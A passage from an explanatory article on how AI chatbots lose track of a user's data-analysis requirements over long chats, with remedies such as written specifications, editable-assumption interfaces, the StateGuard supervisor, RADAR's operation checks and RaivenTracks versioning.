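| Output | Odds ratio for the discount, 95% confidence interval, number of customers; suggest other analyses but do not run them | Extra tests or charts appear |

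The user can add the counts after the first turn or two, once they have checked them.

The chatbot should get these figures by running code. If it has fitted the model with the Python library statsmodels and saved it as `fit`, this line prints the formula, the number of customers in the model and the number in the table who left:

`print(fit.model.formula, int(fit.nobs), df["left"].sum())`

A figure that the language model supplies without using code is much less reliable. Joe Cheng, chief technology officer of the data-science software company Posit, demonstrates this in *Keeping LLMs in Their Lane* (2025). GPT-4.1 correctly gave the length of lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 numbers, but answered 100 for a list of 103 and 1,000 for a list of 10,000.

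Matching counts do not prove that the analysis used the right rows. If the chatbot excludes 100 paying customers instead of the trial accounts, 1,900 rows remain either way. The number of customers who left might reveal the mistake, but only if the two groups left at different rates. The specification can also go out of date. If the user changes the 12-month window at turn 7 and forgets to update the specification, correct code will look wrong when checked against it.

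Pasting the specification back into a long chat only partly restores accuracy. In the split-instruction experiments, a final message with every requirement recovered only about half of what was lost. For a result that matters, it is probably safer to start a new conversation, paste in the whole specification and ask for one script that runs from the original file. If the new result matches the old one, a leftover table probably did not cause it, though both versions could share a mistake in the specification. This advice is an inference from those experiments, which used much shorter tasks.

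Software can keep such a record for a team. *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) describes a system for analysts who share a notebook with an AI assistant. The system infers a rule from each analyst's prompt and lets the analyst edit or approve it. It compares every new prompt with the approved rules and warns of conflicts before the AI writes code. If one analyst has approved a rule to leave out trial accounts, a colleague who asks for "all accounts" should get a warning.

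In a study with 16 analysts, the system made participants more aware of their colleagues' intentions and helped them notice conflicts earlier. But the system checks the prompt, so it can miss code that breaks a rule when the prompt is consistent with that rule.

### Interfaces that show assumptions before the code

A user can correct an assumption more easily if the chatbot shows it before running the code. After watching people struggle with ChatGPT, Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two interfaces on this principle, both using GPT-4 Turbo.

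- Phasewise shows assumptions about each relevant column, then a plan for the whole task, then the code. The user can edit each part before moving on.
- Stepwise divides the task into small steps and shows editable assumptions and code for each.

The researchers compared them with a chat interface that listed its assumptions but did not let users edit them. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two 15-minute tasks on each of the three interfaces. Every task contained two problems that GPT-4 Turbo had failed to solve without help in repeated trial runs. For example, when asked to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, the model overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and did not clean the ratings column.

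Participants felt significantly more in control with Phasewise and Stepwise, and found it easier to check the work and fix mistakes. But they were not clearly faster or more successful. They completed 101 of the 108 tasks, partly because the experimenter gave hints when someone wrongly thought they had finished. How often that happened is therefore more informative than the success rate.

| Interface | Mistaken finishes in 36 tasks | Tasks not completed |
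|---|---|---|
| Chat | 13 | 1 |
| Phasewise | 10 | 2 |
| Stepwise | 8 | 4 |

The new interfaces had fewer mistaken finishes, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). The overall total of 31 is more worrying, because these participants could read code and knew they were responsible for finding the AI's mistakes.

The extra control also had drawbacks. Phasewise showed so much information that participants felt overwhelmed, and some disliked not knowing what Stepwise would do next. In both systems, changing an early assumption regenerated everything after it and discarded any later edits, so people avoided some corrections. The model also sometimes ignored an edited assumption, so a user could see the right assumption on screen above code that didn't follow it.

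Both interfaces had a side panel where users could ask about the data without adding to the main conversation, a feature that would be useful in any chatbot. Participants ran 82 such queries, about three-quarters of them to understand the data and its limitations. A user of an ordinary chatbot can get some of the same benefit by uploading the file to a second chat and checking counts there.

Newer prototypes are designed to direct the user's attention. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises a data-science agent's work at five levels of detail, flags suspicious steps and writes scripts to verify results. In a study with 15 people, those who used it finished in 17 minutes on average, 35% and 9% faster than the other two groups. They were also more confident in their results, but neither speed nor confidence shows that they caught more mistakes.

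*AdaLens* (2026) displays a long analysis as a storyline that shows which columns each step uses. This could help a user notice that the chatbot has dropped a covariate. All 12 participants in its study thought the display would suit long analyses better than a chat window, although they were comparing it with their past experience of chatbots.

Some tools already have similar features, according to *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (2026). In Databox AI Analyst, for example, users can revise the definition of a business metric, and later queries use the revised definition. This would help when a user changes an assumption, since the definition is no longer only in an old message.

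### A record of the analytical state

StateGuard, the system built by Liao and colleagues, takes over the job of remembering the specification. It is a small language model, a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B, that supervises the larger model doing the analysis. For each turn, it records a state with five parts:

S = (I, C, V, N, R)

I is the current question, C is the constraints, V is the variables with their versions, N is the intermediate conclusions, and R is the links to earlier states. In the hospital example, C would include "adults only", V would include the current readmission rate, and R would link that rate to the turn that set the age filter.

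In a conversation, StateGuard works in this order:

1. Before the analysis model starts a turn, StateGuard records the question and constraints. It selects the earlier states that matter and sends their results to the analysis model as hints.
2. After the turn, it adds the new variables and conclusions to the record.
3. It checks the record against the code and its output. It can run a small test program of its own, and a constraint can include one. For "adults only", the program could count the adults in the file, and a rate based on 1,200 patients would then fail.
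4. If the state passes, StateGuard saves it and does not change it again. If not, it tells the analysis model which result looks wrong and why, without supplying the answer.
5. If that doesn't work, it can delete the faulty variables from memory before another attempt. After repeated failures, it can return to an earlier valid state.

When the user revises something, StateGuard links the new state to the old one with an INVALIDATE relation. For example, if the hospital changes its definition of readmission from 30 days to 90 days at turn 7, later turns should stop using the 30-day rate. The old rate stays in the record under its own version, so the user can still ask for it.

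Liao and colleagues tested StateGuard in 2026 on LongDS-Bench, the benchmark of scripted conversations averaging 33 turns. To measure how errors spread, they defined the dependency contamination rate (DCR):

DCR = P(wrong | an earlier result it uses is wrong) − P(wrong | all earlier results it uses are right)

Each P is the share of turns in that situation that are wrong. If 80% of turns that depend on a wrong result are wrong, compared with 20% of turns that depend only on correct results, the DCR is 60 percentage points.

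| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with StateGuard | DCR alone | DCR with StateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.14% | 54.12% | 55.34 | 51.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.33% | 53.16% | 60.56 | 56.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.53% | 54.05% | 62.60 | 56.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.91% | 44.36% | 58.10 | 55.47 |

All four models improved by 7 to 10 points with StateGuard, but they still got nearly half or more of the turns wrong. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain runs from 1.7 to 14.1 points, so the true benefit could be small. Scores from different set-ups are also hard to compare. Even without StateGuard, DeepSeek scored about 12.5 points higher in this test than in the benchmark's original test, which is a larger difference than the gain from StateGuard.

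DCR falls modestly, and it probably overstates how much errors spread. A confusing dataset makes both early and late turns more likely to be wrong, which raises DCR even if no error carries over.

An untrained Qwen3-8B supervisor did not help DeepSeek when it had the same memory, tools and ability to request repairs as StateGuard, but no instructions on what to record or when to check it. DeepSeek's accuracy was 43.16% with this supervisor and 44.53% without one. Giving the untrained supervisor StateGuard's instructions raised accuracy to 47.50%, and training it raised accuracy to 54.05%. The structure of the record therefore seems to matter, but more than half of the gain came from training.

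StateGuard helped mostly by supplying context. With DeepSeek, 1,827 of StateGuard's 1,863 hints gave the model earlier results, and the other 36 pointed to an error. This is consistent with models' difficulty in choosing the right version of a filter or definition, even when it is in the conversation.

The same mechanism can spread a mistake. In an analysis of a survey of data scientists, StateGuard saved wrong counts of job listings as valid and later retrieved them for the analysis model, which used them to calculate percentages. Overall, 350 turns changed from wrong to right with StateGuard, and 140 changed from right to wrong. Some of those 140 may be ordinary variation between runs, but Liao and colleagues linked up to 73 of them to StateGuard.

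StateGuard is also slow. With DeepSeek, it made about 134 model calls per conversation, at 18 seconds each. The analysis pauses during these calls, which adds roughly 40 minutes over 33 turns. Weak models improved little. Qwen3-32B, for instance, went from 5.12% to 5.63%, since a better record can't make up for an inability to do the analysis.

### Checks while the code runs

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan and colleagues present RADAR, a system that checks individual operations. They built it in response to silent errors like those of DS-STAR, an agent they had audited. DS-STAR already reviewed its own work repeatedly, so another general instruction to check the answer was unlikely to be enough.

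RADAR makes the model use eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query. The model must specify the inputs and settings for each operation in a fixed format. RADAR records the results and uses them to check later operations.

- The model filters a table for "United States", but the column contains only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR rejects the filter and returns the actual values. It does this only if it has a complete list, because a value missing from a sample could still be elsewhere in the column.
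- The model joins two tables without specifying which rows match. RADAR blocks the join until the model gives a matching rule or confirms that it wants every combination.
- A filter or join returns no rows. RADAR lets the result stand, since it may be right, but shows the model the values involved.

Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on 1,054 single tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both.

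| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Errors in transforming data, share of delivered results | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Errors of scope or selection, share of delivered results | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The checks account for only part of the improvement, because RADAR also explores the files more carefully before it starts. With the checks switched off, it made 377 silent errors, which suggests that they prevented about 90. Even with the checks on, RADAR was faster and cheaper than DS-STAR on the 104 tasks of one benchmark, taking 89 seconds per task instead of 307 and costing $1.16 in total instead of $3.47.

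Errors of scope or selection, such as using the wrong rows, hardly decreased. The hospital's turn-9 script shows why they are difficult to catch. The file it loads and the column it averages both exist, and it contains no join or filter to check. It conflicts only with the user's request at turn 2 to include just adults.

RADAR checks operations against the data but relies on the model to interpret the request. If the model misinterprets which patients the user wants, the checks can confirm only that its query is technically sound. A second model that checks the interpretation would not fully solve the problem, because it could also misinterpret the request.

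The benchmarks used single requests, so they did not test whether RADAR can preserve a filter from one turn to the next. To preserve one, RADAR would need a list of standing requirements that software can test. For example, "adults only" could become a rule that the lowest age in every table must be at least 18. A written specification or StateGuard's record could supply such rules, and a check like RADAR's could apply them before the code runs.

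### Returning to an earlier version

Users who find a departure from their request still have to undo it. Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier data cleaning leaves the old code and replies in the conversation. Clearing the code environment is not a reliable alternative, because it hurt analyses that had been going well.

*RaivenTracks* (Hugie, Irger and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to save and restore versions of a conversation about charts. The language model turns the user's request into a structured description of the chart, which ordinary software then draws. When the user runs a new description, the system saves it in a tree together with the conversation so far. To restore a version, the software redraws the chart from the saved description, so the model does not have to interpret the request again.

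If a chart went wrong at turn 5 and the user notices at turn 9, they can return to turn 4 and start a new branch. The faulty branch stays in the tree for comparison.

Three visualisation researchers tried the system in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, recreating four charts. The third chart reused part of the first but nothing from the second, and all three participants went back to the first chart and branched from it. For the fourth, one participant chose a less complete starting point than the others and had to rebuild a histogram. The tasks favoured branching and there was no comparison group, so the pilot shows only that people can use the tree. One participant expected to get lost in a larger tree.

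RaivenTracks saves the description of the chart but not the data. If someone changes the data file, restoring an old version can produce a different chart without warning. Users who save their own scripts face the same problem, which they can avoid by keeping a dated copy of the data with each script.

### Choosing a remedy

The table below compares the remedies. No experiment has tested them against one another, so the middle columns are judgments based on how each remedy works.

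| Remedy | Best at catching | Likely to miss | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | All four kinds of departure, if the user checks every line | Choices the user did not think to write down | A few minutes to write, then a check of each important result |
| Editable assumptions | Changed assumptions and methods, before the code runs | Code that ignores the text on screen | Reading and approving each plan or step |
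| StateGuard | Dropped constraints and outdated definitions | Errors that are consistent with its own record | Little for the user, but a lot of computing time |
| RADAR | Faulty joins and filters that match nothing | A filter missing from the code | Little for the user |
| RaivenTracks | Nothing by itself, but it makes a known mistake easier to undo | Changes to the data file | Finding the right version |

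The automatic systems cover method substitution and unsolicited analysis least well. LongDS-Bench and RADAR's benchmarks mainly score final answers, so an extra chart beside a correct answer would not lower the chatbot's score. For now, the model and output lines of a written specification are probably the most practical protection against both.

How much a user needs to check also depends on how visible a mistake would be. Cheng distinguishes three ways of working. The developer can limit the chatbot to a narrow task, such as writing database queries for a dashboard that displays every query. The user can supervise every small change, which suits the appearance of a chart because a bad colour or overlapping label is obvious. Or the user can let the chatbot explore quickly and review the work later, which Cheng describes as building up "review debt".

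Most long analyses in a chat follow the last of these patterns. That pattern is reasonable for exploration, as long as the user reviews the work before anyone acts on it. A one-page specification written at the start makes the review easier, because the user can check the final script against it instead of searching 30 turns of conversation for the requirements.
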